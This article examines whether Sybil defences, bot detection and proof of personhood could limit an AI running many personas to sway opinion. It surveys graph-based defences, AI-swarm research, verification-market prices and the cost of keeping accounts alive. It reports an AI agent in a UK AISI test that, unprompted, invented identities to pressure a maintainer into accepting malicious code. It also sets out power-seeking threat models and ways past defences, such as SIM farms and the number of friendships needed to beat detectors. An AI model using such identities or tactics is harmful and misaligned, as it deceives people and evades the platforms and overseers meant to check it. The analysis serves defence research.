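# Do bot detection and proof of personhood limit how much social influence an AI can gain with many identities?

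## Why would limits on fake identities matter for an AI that can run many copies of itself?

Social networks, discussion forums and online polls mostly treat each account as one participant, so somebody who opens fifty accounts can speak, vote or applaud fifty times. Computer scientists call this use of many identities by one actor a Sybil attack. Platforms defend themselves by making accounts harder to open, for example by requiring a fee or a phone number, and by searching for false accounts and removing them. A newer proposal is proof of personhood, any method of showing that an identity belongs to a real person who has not already registered.

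Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the old problem of fake identities bigger because one model can write as thousands of different people at once and answer each correspondent in character. If such an AI tried to sway opinion, on somebody's orders or on its own, it would have to get past bot detection and proof of personhood to reach its audience. How much these defences would limit its influence depends on what they make scarce.

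An instance is one running copy of an AI model. An identity is an account or credential that others on a network treat as one participant. A persona is the invented character that an identity presents, with a name, a biography, a style and a memory. The numbers of instances, identities and personas can differ, since one instance can write for twenty personas in turn. A persona can also move from one instance to another if the record of its past conversations moves too.

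An influence campaign run by people is slow to add workers, personas and accounts. In *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, Swed and Giemza describe a troll farm in St Petersburg that employed hundreds of workers to run bots and fake accounts for the Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. Those workers needed wages and sleep, and each could keep track of only so many personas. An AI needs only more computing power to run another instance of itself, and a few paragraphs of description and some storage to add a persona. It can also fill in registration forms quickly, but it depends on others for its identities, because the social network decides whether to issue each account and whether to keep it open. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI found that the people it catches typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts,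 so they still have to obtain accounts separately.

### From computing power to influence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" as one of six AI "superpowers", along with economic productivity, hacking, strategizing, technology research and the ability to improve its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains that an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

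Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, needed no such bar. His report concerns AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and it lists the means they might use. Computing resources would let a system run many copies of itself. The copies might coordinate and share information much better than human groups do. Money could come from theft, investment or honest trade, and social influence could come from manipulating political debate, lobbying, sowing mistrust or backing particular candidates. Carlsmith did not put these entries together into one route, but they fit together easily:

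1. Influence over people helps with almost any goal.
2. An AI with money or computing power can run many instances that work together.
3. On a network that counts accounts, those instances can pass for a crowd only if each voice has an identity of its own.
4. People take cues from what many others seem to think, so a false crowd moves them more than a single speaker would.
5. Whatever makes identities scarce therefore reduces the influence that a given amount of money or computing power can buy.

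The term "conversion friction" describes the money or time an actor spends, or the exposure it risks, when it turns one resource into another, as in that last step. Identity checks are one of several sources of friction on this route.

The steps differ in strength. For the first, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites mathematical work by Turner and co-authors, who found that power-seeking statistically tends to be the best strategy across a wide range of possible objectives. Training does not draw a system's objectives at random from that range, so the finding makes power-seeking a reasonable worry but is far from enough to predict it in any given model. The second step is close to plain fact. The third holds only where an AI needs to look like many separate people. An AI that speaks openly to millions of users through a single product, or that pays people to speak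 for it, avoids the checks altogether.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, an empirical claim about how people respond. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, holds that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, though it remains open whether the campaigns move public opinion. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book that the reading group quotes, objected more generally to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Carlsmith himself thought the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", and he noted that success depends on the opposition a system meets as much as on its own ability. Identity checks would be part of that opposition.

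### The 2026 warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, published in *Science* on 22 January 2026, is the fullest statement of the worry about crowds of AI-controlled identities. Its 22 authors, including Bostrom, come from computer science, psychology, political science and journalism. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

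Older networks of false accounts relied on repetition. Their operators scheduled posts by hand, followed rigid scripts and inflated likes and shares until the platform's ranking software showed the material to more people. Detectors looked for this repetition, because accounts that behave too much alike are unlikely to be independent. A swarm of AI-run accounts can vary its wording, slang and posting hours. It can map who talks to whom, pick a community to join, test many versions of a message and spread the one that works. It can also stay for years, after a paid crew would have moved on.

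A case from mid-2023 suggests that AI-written accounts already left few traces. Researchers found a network of more than a thousand such accounts, which they named "fox8", promoting cryptocurrency scams on X. One of the researchers recalls in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) that they spotted it because careless programmers had let through posts in which the language model refused an instruction and described itself as an AI. The team's own detection tool, Botometer, could not tell the accounts from human ones.

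Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many independent people agree. A swarm of AI-run accounts could plant the same story in largely separate communities and then endorse it from many accounts in each. Readers who judge what is normal by what their peers say would adjust their views to match, even if no single post persuaded them.

Fake identities can make one source's opinion look like many independent opinions. Suppose 100 people each estimate some quantity, with no shared bias and a typical error of σ. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of σ/√100, a tenth of one person's. But if one operator writes all 100 estimates from a single guess, the average still has a typical error of σ. A reader who thinks the estimates came from 100 separate people will believe the average is ten times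 more precise than it is.

The *Science* paper proposes several measures to counter this. Platforms would continuously monitor for coordination that independent people would be unlikely to produce, and outsiders would audit that monitoring. Researchers would test the detectors on simulated swarms. Users could switch on "AI shields" that label or hide suspect posts, and an "AI Influence Observatory" of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies would pool evidence. Platforms would stop paying for engagement that swarms produce. The paper also considers using openly labelled AI agents to answer false campaigns, but describes this as perhaps the most dangerous of its proposals, because a government could use such agents against its critics.

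To verify identity, they suggest cryptographic attestations, verified but anonymous posting, repeated verification and small subscription fees. They don't expect these measures to solve the problem completely. Millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, thieves can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to hide their names. The stated aim is to make manipulation costlier and more likely to be discovered. A companion essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, makes the bolder claim that a stamp proving each account belongs to a unique human would make it "financially ruinous" to run ten thousand accounts in secret, but it gives no figures to support this.

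The article is a warning, and it labels its routes to harm "conditional claims". It doesn't count the swarms in operation or estimate their effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that detected no effect on opinions or turnout from even the best-known precedent, the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content. They think AI could lift the limits on cost and speed that held back such human crews, which is plausible but so far untested at scale.

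Reports differ on how far AI swarms have developed because they count different things. Marcus and colleagues say the danger "is not hypothetical" and cite a Russia-linked bot farm of 968 AI-enhanced X accounts that the US Department of Justice disrupted in July 2024. *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (UBC News, 2026), an article from the university of one of the *Science* authors, says full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". Both can be right, because a centrally managed set of fake accounts with AI-written posts is not yet a swarm that coordinates itself. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicitly and reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

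Research on simulated influence campaigns has advanced faster than observation of real ones. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) ran campaigns with up to 100,000 agents on an artificial platform, recording who saw what and how the simulated population's beliefs changed. These runs can help researchers test defences and understand tactics, but they cannot show how many real people would change their minds, because the experimenter sets the simulated beliefs and the rules for changing them.

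### A person directing the AI, and an AI acting unasked

People chose the aims of nearly every documented influence operation that uses AI. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Anthropic had uncovered a commercial service that used its model Claude to run 100 personas on Facebook and X. The service engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts in support of several countries' political interests, and its operators favoured persistence over sudden popularity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used false-front journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages.

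There is much less evidence of AIs seeking influence unasked. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a case from its tests of hacking skill in late July. An AI agent working on a set challenge invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. However, AISI had given it open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and cannot yet say how far the agent treated the situation as real or how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

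Whether the operator is a human or an AI acting alone matters for defence because a human has a face, a passport and perhaps employees who have their own. The AI has none of these, so a check that takes a person one afternoon might stop it completely, unless it can find somebody willing to pass the check on its behalf.

### How many identities can an actor keep alive?

A small model makes it possible to compare defences that otherwise look unalike. Suppose an actor opens *r* identities per day and each survives for *L* days on average before the platform removes it. In the long run the number alive at once is

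N = r × L

Queueing theorists know this relation as Little's law. Now let *c* be the cost of opening one identity and *m* the cost of running it for a day, including the computing power for its posts. Holding N steady means replacing N/L identities every day, so

daily upkeep = N × (c/L + m)

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. If an AI opens 100 accounts a day and each lasts 30 days, N is 3,000. If each account costs $1 to open and 5 cents a day to run, upkeep is $250 a day: $100 to open replacements and $150 to run the accounts.

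Suppose better detection halves the average life of an account to 15 days. An actor who can open at most 100 accounts a day drops from 3,000 identities to 1,500. An actor who can open 200 a day keeps all 3,000 but pays $350 instead of $250, an increase of 40%.

Cheaper AI lowers the other term, running costs. If those fell to zero, upkeep in the first example would fall from $250 to $100, because the price of replacing lost accounts does not depend on the cost of running the model. As models get cheaper, identity checks therefore account for a larger share of the total cost.

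Most defences put a price on each identity. An actor with a daily budget B can sustain at most B/(c/L + m) identities, where c is the cost of opening an account, L is its life in days and m is its daily running cost, so ten times the budget supports ten times the identities. To hold an actor with $250 a day to 300 identities instead of 3,000, the defender would have to raise the opening cost from $1 to $23.50, if account life and running costs stayed the same. Even at that price, the ten thousand accounts that Marcus and colleagues want to make ruinously expensive would cost about $3 million a year, which would deter a small swindler but which a government could easily afford.

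A hard cap limits how many accounts an actor can hold, however much it spends. If a network allowed one account per living person and checked this perfectly, an actor with no people behind it would have no accounts, even with a thousand times the budget. In practice, some people may sell or lend their right to an account, and then an actor can get more accounts by spending more, though each may be expensive.

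Unlike both of these limits, a delay by itself restricts how soon a crowd of accounts can appear but not how large it eventually gets. A platform might make new accounts wait 30 days before strangers can see their posts, but ten thousand accounts can all wait at the same time. An actor who starts early enough avoids most of the effect. Delay has more effect when detection works during the wait. If every account runs the same risk of removal each day, the share that survives a wait of D days is e^(−D/L), where L is the average account life in days. With a 30-day wait and a 30-day average life, that share is 37%, so only about 1,100 of the 3,000 identities in the first example would be old enough to use.

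| Measure | What it changes | What more money does for the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up fee or phone check | raises *c* | buys more identities |
| Faster detection and removal | shortens *L* | pays for replacements, if the actor can open them fast enough |
| Repeated verification | raises *m*, and shortens *L* for accounts that fail | pays for the repeat checks |
| Waiting period | postpones use | little, unless older accounts are for sale |
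| One account per person | caps N | nothing, while the check holds |

None of these quantities measures influence, which depends on N and on how much each identity adds. An account that nobody reads can add nothing, but a single account can add a lot if the right person reads it. The agent in AISI's test had only several identities, and it aimed all of them at one person who could approve the code.

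## Can an open network stop one actor from holding many identities?

To limit each person to one account, a network has to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. This is hard even in principle on an open network, which people join without any authority vouching for them. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which gave the problem its name, showed that a computer can learn very little about strangers from their messages alone.

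Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files or do calculations for one another. These systems protect against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines, which helps only if the machines are actually distinct. In his model, participants communicate through a shared network that delivers each message to all the others within a fixed time. They can't see one another, only identities, which are names that persist from message to message. Anyone can create a new identity for free by generating a cryptographic key. Honest participants present one identity each, and dishonest ones present as many as they can get accepted. The model's assumptions favour the defender, since messages always arrive and nobody can jam the network, so a defence that fails in the model is unlikely to work on the real internet.

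A participant deciding whether to accept a newcomer can rely on a trusted authority, its own tests, or the word of others it has already accepted. Personhood credentials rely on a trusted authority. Douceur asked how well a network without such an authority could stop one actor from holding many identities.

### Tests of computing power, storage and bandwidth

Two strangers can prove directly that they are two only by doing something at the same moment that one of them could not do alone. Douceur described three such tests:

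- **Bandwidth:** ask every identity to reply at once, and ignore replies that miss a short deadline.
- **Storage:** send each identity a large block of unique data that it cannot compress, then ask for random excerpts.
- **Computing power:** set each identity its own puzzle, such as finding a number that makes a scrambling function produce a result ending in *n* binary zeros. The work doubles with each extra zero, while checking the answer takes a single calculation.

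All three have the same limit. Let *r* be the resources of the weakest participant that the network wants to admit, and *R* those of the attacker. Since the weakest participant must be able to pass, no test can require more than *r*. The attacker can therefore pass at least *R*/*r* (rounded down) tests at once and hold that many identities.

Suppose a network sets a computing puzzle that an old phone can just manage to solve, and an attacker has as much computing power as 50,000 old phones. The attacker can get 50,000 identities. Doubling the puzzle's difficulty would cut that to 25,000, but it would also lock out everyone with an old phone. The network would lose nearly all its honest users long before it limited the attacker to one identity. A resource test therefore does least to restrict the actors with the most computing power, and it is especially weak against an AI that runs thousands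 of instances, because such an AI already has a great deal of it.

If the network tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can pass the test for one identity, then reuse the same machines to pass for the next, without limit. Douceur found no way to prevent this with tests of computing power or bandwidth. Storage tests make it easier to prevent, because the network can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data for as long as the identity exists. The attacker must then keep storage set aside for every identity. Honest participants must also fill most of their disks with test data, although Douceur noted that the data might be worth storing anyway.

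### Newcomers who have others to vouch for them

Testing everybody directly is slow, so a network might accept any newcomer if *q* existing participants vouch for them. This is worse because an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If *q* is 10, for example, an attacker with ten false identities can add ten thousand more.

An attacker with the resources for only one identity can still gain many if honest participants run their tests at different times. It presents one name to the first ten participants, a second name to the next ten, and so on. Each name then has the ten honest participants it needs to vouch for it, so an attacker among 1,000 honest participants gets 100 identities.

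Without an authority, a network is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and the network requires more vouchers for an identity than there are bad participants. Douceur thought that no large system could meet these conditions. His result assumes that participants know nothing of each other except what arrives through the cloud, but people on a social network often know each other from elsewhere.

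### Friendships as evidence

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) built a defence on that knowledge in *SybilGuard*. They reasoned that an attacker can create unlimited accounts but can't so easily make real people trust them. On a map of the network, each account is a dot and each friendship is a line. The false accounts, called Sybils, can have any number of lines among themselves, but lines between Sybils and real people, called attack edges, should be scarce. If 10,000 Sybils connect to the rest of the network through 20 attack edges, cutting those 20 lines detaches all of them. Groups of real people are rarely so easy to detach.

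Searching the map for such weak points takes too much computation, so SybilGuard uses random walks. A random walk starts at one account and repeatedly moves to a random friend of the current account. After enough steps, it is almost impossible to infer where the walk began from where it is now. The number of steps this takes, for some chosen meaning of "almost", is the network's mixing time. A network is fast-mixing if its mixing time grows only in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the number of people. About ten steps might then be enough for a million people.

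A random walk that starts at an honest account rarely crosses to a fake one if few links, called attack edges, connect the two groups. In a network with *n* honest accounts and *g* attack edges, a walk of *w* steps from a randomly chosen honest account crosses an attack edge with a probability of at most g × w / n. SybilGuard relies on this bound.

1. Each account draws up a fixed, random routing rule that pairs every incoming friendship with an outgoing one. A walk that arrives from Ann might always leave towards Bob.
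2. Each account sends a walk of *w* steps along these rules and registers its cryptographic key with everyone on the path.
3. When one account wants to check another, it compares their two paths. If the paths cross, and the account at the crossing confirms the registration, the newcomer is in.

Honest accounts usually pass because two sets of about √n random picks from *n* accounts are likely to overlap, as in the birthday problem. A walk needs about log *n* steps to reach a properly random account, so *w* must be on the order of √n log n to make about √n such picks.

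Sybils can reach an honest person's path only through an attack edge. Because the routing rules are fixed, all walks that enter through the same attack edge follow the same path from there. They differ only in how many steps they have left. That number has at most *w* possible values, and each value allows one registration. An attack edge therefore lets in at most about *w* Sybils, no matter how many the attacker creates.

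That is still a lot, and in 2008 Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, brought the order of the bound down from √n log n to log n. Each account now sends out *r* short walks, each about as long as the mixing time, and only the last friendship on each walk counts. A newcomer gets in if one of its walks ends on the same friendship as one of the checker's. The attacker can plant at most r × w × g false registrations. If the network has *m* friendships, each of the checker's *r* walks ends with equal probability on any of 2m directed links, so the expected number of matches with false registrations is at most

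r × (r × w × g) / 2m

The design sets *r* in proportion to √m, so *m* cancels out and what remains grows like g × w, or g log n. A second rule caps how many newcomers each of the checker's walks can admit, which limits the damage when one of those walks enters the Sybil region.

### A network of a million people

In simulations with a million honest accounts, Yu and colleagues found that SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 Sybils per attack edge and SybilLimit accepted about 10. The table multiplies these figures by *g*, the number of real friends made by an attacker who can create unlimited accounts.

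| Attack edges (*g*) | Highest chance that a 10-step walk crosses one | Sybils let in by SybilGuard | Sybils let in by SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2 million | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20 million | 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 50% | no limit | 500,000 |

Under SybilGuard, an attacker needs only 500 friendships for false accounts to outnumber real people, and beyond roughly 15,000 friendships SybilGuard's guarantee no longer holds. Under SybilLimit, the attacker needs nearly 100,000 friendships for false accounts to equal real people in number.

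SybilLimit also proves that no defence that looks only at mixing can do much better. If an attacker attaches a small cluster of *c* false accounts to each of *g* real people, the enlarged network mixes as fast as any ordinary network of its size. Such a defence therefore can't distinguish the false accounts from real ones, and will admit some fixed number of Sybils per attack edge. When *c* is 1, for example, a false account with one real friend looks exactly like a newcomer with one real friend.

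*Distributed Computing Column 43*, a survey from 2011, covers seven systems built on this idea. Most were meant for networks with no central operator. A company that owns a social network, however, can see the whole map of friendships and does not need its users to run a protocol. In 2012, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank for such companies (*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*). Staff first check a few accounts by hand and give them a stock of "trust". At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After about log *n* steps, the program stops, divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

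Trust has to stop spreading early for the ranking to work. In a toy network of five real and four false accounts, 648 units of trust started on two of the real ones. After four steps, all five real accounts had more trust per friend than any false one. After more than fifty steps, trust had leaked across the attack edges until every account had about the same amount per friend, so the ranking was useless. If the attacker's friendships fall at random and the honest region is fast-mixing, the number of Sybils that outrank real users is of the order of g log n, similar to the bound for SybilLimit.

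### How many real friends do false accounts have?

All these bounds rise with *g*. SybilGuard describes making many honest friends as ["quite difficult to do on a large scale"](#), but without data on how people respond to friend requests from false accounts.

In 2011, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 social bots, software-controlled accounts that pose as people, on Facebook for eight weeks. *The Socialbot Network* reports that the bots sent 8,570 friend requests, fewer than two a day each. People accepted up to 80% of requests, with the highest rate among those who already shared friends with the bot. *Accelerating Graph Processing on Hybrid Systems*, a slide deck from the same team, gives an overall acceptance rate of 35.7%, although its counts of bots and requests differ slightly from the paper's. By either count, people accepted more than 3,000 requests. Facebook's defences blocked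 20% of the bots, and only because users had reported them.

These primitive bots had attractive profile photos and could post snippets of text from around the web, but they could not hold a conversation. Even so, 3,000 attack edges would let about 30,000 Sybils past SybilLimit on a million-node network.

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied fake accounts (Sybils) that spammers had made on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Renren gave them its internal records and about 660,000 accounts it had banned. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 Sybils, users accepted 26% of the Sybils' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. The spammers made up for the low acceptance rate by sending many requests.

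Most of the banned accounts, between 70% and 80% by the paper's varying figures, had no links to other Sybils. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 friendships among themselves and 9,848,881 with real users. Most of the links within this group were accidental, because the spammers' software sought out popular users and some of those were other Sybils. The links appeared at random points in the accounts' lives, whereas an attacker who wanted a cluster would have linked its own accounts first.

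That comes to 155 attack edges per Sybil. SybilLimit admits around ten Sybils per attack edge, so on these figures it could have admitted more than 1,500 times as many false accounts as the group contained. The accounts in this group probably had more friends than most, since an account with many friends is more likely to connect to another Sybil by chance. But the bound excludes Sybils only when there are fewer than about 0.1 attack edges per Sybil, and no plausible correction would reduce 155 to that level.

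The defenders replied that they meant closer ties than friendships on Facebook or Renren. SybilGuard assumes colleagues or relatives who exchange a secret key outside the network, for instance by telephone, and a platform could likewise count only its strongest ties. Cao and colleagues added that networks differ, since false accounts did form dense clusters on Tuenti, the invitation-only Spanish network where they tested SybilRank. They also correctly pointed out that graph defences require only that Sybils have few links with real users, not that they cluster. The Renren count of these attack edges is therefore stronger evidence against the defences than the missing clusters.

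### Are real people well enough connected?

The bounds also assume that the honest part of the network mixes fast. The SybilLimit paper tested this on Friendster, LiveJournal and a co-authorship network of computer scientists. Random walks of 10 steps were long enough on the two social networks, but the co-authorship network needed 15, and there each attack edge let in about 20 Sybils instead of 10. Co-authorship is closer to the strong ties the theory assumes, so a stricter definition of friendship may let in more Sybils per attack edge. The tests also excluded people with fewer than five links, whom random walks have the most trouble reaching.

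Cao and colleagues cite later measurements showing that some social networks mix more slowly than the theory assumes. At Tuenti, random walks from ordinary users typically needed up to about 100 steps to mix, even within a single community. Slow mixing hurts honest users because a small language community with few outside friends can look much like a cluster of Sybils when random walks are used to detect them.

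In 2010 Viswanath and co-authors explained why. The existing schemes used different mathematics, but they all found the community around a trusted account and treated everyone outside it as suspect. On a network that divides into distinct communities, such a scheme shuts out real people. SybilRank's proof also assumes that an attacker's links to real people are placed at random, but an attacker can do better by befriending people close to the trusted accounts. SybilRank tries to fix the first problem by placing trusted accounts in every large community. The second problem remains. In simulations, all the schemes that SybilRank's designers compared performed worse when the attacker's links to real people clustered near a trusted account, although SybilRank's results worsened least.

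Alvisi, Clement and Panconesi (2013), in the survey *Sok*, accepted the connection between Sybil defence and community detection and built on it. They worked out how Sybil defence relates to the theory of random walks, and so identified a community-detection algorithm with provable guarantees. This answers the complaint that the schemes were only community detection with no firm theoretical basis. However, every guarantee of this kind requires attack edges to be scarce, and the result does not make them scarcer.

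### SybilRank's trial at Tuenti

The best evidence in favour of graph defences comes from the social network Tuenti, which had about 11 million users when Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on its full friendship map from August 2011. Staff inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking and found that nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. When Tuenti's 14 moderators followed up reports from users, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. The researchers estimated that finding 180,000 fakes would take 570 hours of work with the ranking and 10,300 hours without it.

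The share of fakes fell abruptly to about half just above the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts, and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fake accounts that had befriended many real users and so ranked among them. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so the number of these accounts is unknown. The trial shows that SybilRank saves moderators a great deal of time, but not what proportion of all fakes it catches.

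A simulation by the same team suggests that the method weakens quickly. The team connected 5,000 Sybils to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users through 1,500 friendships (called attack edges), fewer than one for every three Sybils. SybilRank then ranked a random real user above a random Sybil 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### An attacker that is good at making friends

Friendships with real people are much of what an AI wants if it is trying to sway opinion, because people listen to their friends, whereas a spammer needs them only as a step toward selling something. Each friendship between a real person and one of the AI's personas is also an attack edge, so the bound on its fake identities loosens as it succeeds.

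Suppose the AI runs *N* personas with an average of *f* real friends each, and the defence admits *k* Sybils per attack edge. The personas then have f × N attack edges, so the defence can admit k × f × N false accounts. It excludes some of the AI's personas only if k × f is less than 1. With SybilLimit's *k* of about 10, the personas would need to average fewer than one real friend per ten personas. Personas with so few friends would persuade hardly anyone. Even the theoretical optimum would not help much, since a defence that uses only the network's structure cannot distinguish a persona with one real friend from a shy person.

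The Facebook and Renren figures predate chatbots and probably understate what a language model could do, since people accepted requests even from bots that could not talk. A persona that reads someone's posts, answers sensibly and remembers last month's conversation should get more than 26% of its requests accepted. It could also join one circle of friends instead of collecting strangers, which would hide another of the signs that exposed Renren's Sybils. SybilGuard's exchange of keys by telephone also looks less secure when software can speak. Counting only friendships made face to face would still stop an AI that had no people to meet others on its behalf, but it would also exclude everyone whose friends live far away.

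Some later defences try to handle an attacker who has many friends. *Integro* first predicts which real users are likely to accept a false account's request, then gives their friendships less weight so that less trust flows through them. The prediction only has to be better than random guessing. Boshmaf (2016) reported that at Tuenti this made detection up to ten times as precise as with SybilRank. *Integro* works best if the victims are an identifiable, careless minority. If an AI could befriend cautious people too, it would be harder to tell whose friendships to discount.

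*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a system tested on Facebook that detects fake new accounts from their first few friend requests, before they have built up a circle of friends. It uses both whom an account approaches and how those people respond, since people treat fakes and real users differently. It ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real newcomer more than 90% of the time. However, people's responses are a useful signal only as long as they can sense that something is off about a stranger, and a persuasive AI would try to keep them from sensing it.

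Graph defences remain useful against accounts with no real friends, which can inflate a poll or a follower count. But they apply mainly to networks where friendship is mutual. Where anyone can reply to a stranger's public post, a persona can reach readers without an attack edge, unless the platform hides accounts that fail the graph check.

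## What does it cost to open a fake account?

Large platforms check new users in up to three ways: they text a code to a phone number, set a puzzle, and examine the device and internet connection. These checks limit fake accounts only if the person or AI opening them runs short of phone numbers, people to solve the puzzles, or separate devices and connections. An AI may be able to solve the puzzles itself, but it has to get phone numbers from somebody else.

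### Phone numbers, puzzles and devices

In phone verification, the platform sends a one-time code to the newcomer's number and opens the account once the newcomer enters it. Mobile operators thus play part of the role of the trusted authority that Douceur's open network lacked. However, an operator vouches only that a number works, and one customer can hold many numbers. Vendors exploit this with SIM farms, equipment that holds many SIM cards (the chips that link a phone to its number), and sell single uses of a number to anyone who wants to pass the check.

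A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out every photo with a traffic light. CAPTCHAs were already a weak barrier before 2025. In a 2023 study by Searles and co-authors, 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use and were generally slower and less accurate than the bots described in earlier research. In 2024, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer used modest image-recognition software to solve every image puzzle they tried from Google's reCAPTCHA v2. They also found signs that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human.

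These tests predate the models of 2026, which are much better at reading images and using a web browser. The puzzles alone probably no longer stop these models. That is an inference from the older results, and a measured success rate would be better evidence. A CAPTCHA can still slow down a simple script.

Device and network checks look for many accounts that share equipment or an internet address. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages in which a few devices connected to a disproportionately large number of accounts. The operators claimed to be in many countries, but Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. Meta removed these accounts after they began posting, so the case is better evidence that device checks can detect fake accounts than that they can block them at sign-up.

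A failed attempt can also cost more than the phone number, because some platforms ban an IP address after a failed registration. Vendors sell ways to disguise where traffic comes from, which adds to the cost.

### The Cambridge index of verification prices

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025), Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues measured the market for phone verification. Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The team identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and calculated prices from four at a time, keeping others in reserve. The study covers 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

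Prices differed enormously by country, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

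Prices also differed by platform. The global average was about $0.08 for Meta, the dating app Grindr and the shopping service Shopify, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. It was $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Roozenbeek suggested to Reuters that prices may be higher for messaging apps because they vet newcomers more strictly (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*). WhatsApp said it screens users with "technical and behavioral signals" as well as phone numbers.

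The figures are asking prices. According to the index's *Methodology*, each average gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock, so it reflects what vendors offer, which may differ from what customers buy. The index also misses anyone who doesn't use the open market. Dek suspects that governments often rely on their own closed infrastructure, though they may contract some work out to smaller vendors. Samuel Woolley, an academic who reviewed the paper, told Reuters that its way of measuring the cost was sound.

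To see whether political campaigns affect this market, the team examined prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to the fact that Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers to other users. A campaign needs local numbers to pass as local on those apps, while most Facebook readers won't notice that an account posting about an election was registered in another country.

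Higher demand is a reasonable explanation, but the prices don't show who was buying or why. The increases were also small. At the global average price, a 15% increase adds about 15 cents to a WhatsApp verification, or roughly $1,500 to an order of 10,000. If political operators were buying heavily before these elections, vendors supplied them without raising prices much.

### The upkeep of 10,000 accounts

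In the model of upkeep, the price of a verification is part of *c*, the cost of opening an account. Suppose an AI maintains 10,000 accounts on a platform where a verification costs $0.10 and an account lasts ten days on average. It must replace 1,000 accounts a day. If every verification works, the verifications cost $100 a day, or $36,500 a year.

Not every verification works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to open US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If a fraction *p* of paid attempts succeeds, an account takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so

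daily cost of replacements = (N/L) × price / p

where N is the number of accounts and L is their average life in days. With a success rate of 21%, the AI needs about 4,760 attempts a day, which cost $476 if the provider charges for failures. With a success rate of 90%, it needs about 1,110 attempts and pays $111. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay the better provider up to 4.3 times as much per attempt.

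Much of the difference in success came from the kind of SIM. Virtual numbers, which communications companies sell to businesses in bulk, often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms now block them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary mobile operator is much harder to tell from a normal customer's.

The country and platform can affect the cost more than the failure rate does. The same 1,000 replacements would cost $4,930 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, if they used Japanese numbers at $4.93 each and none failed. At WhatsApp's average price, they would cost $1,020 a day.

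The $100 a day also leaves out most of what it takes to make an account useful:

- **Ageing:** an account may need to exist for weeks before a platform or its users trust it.
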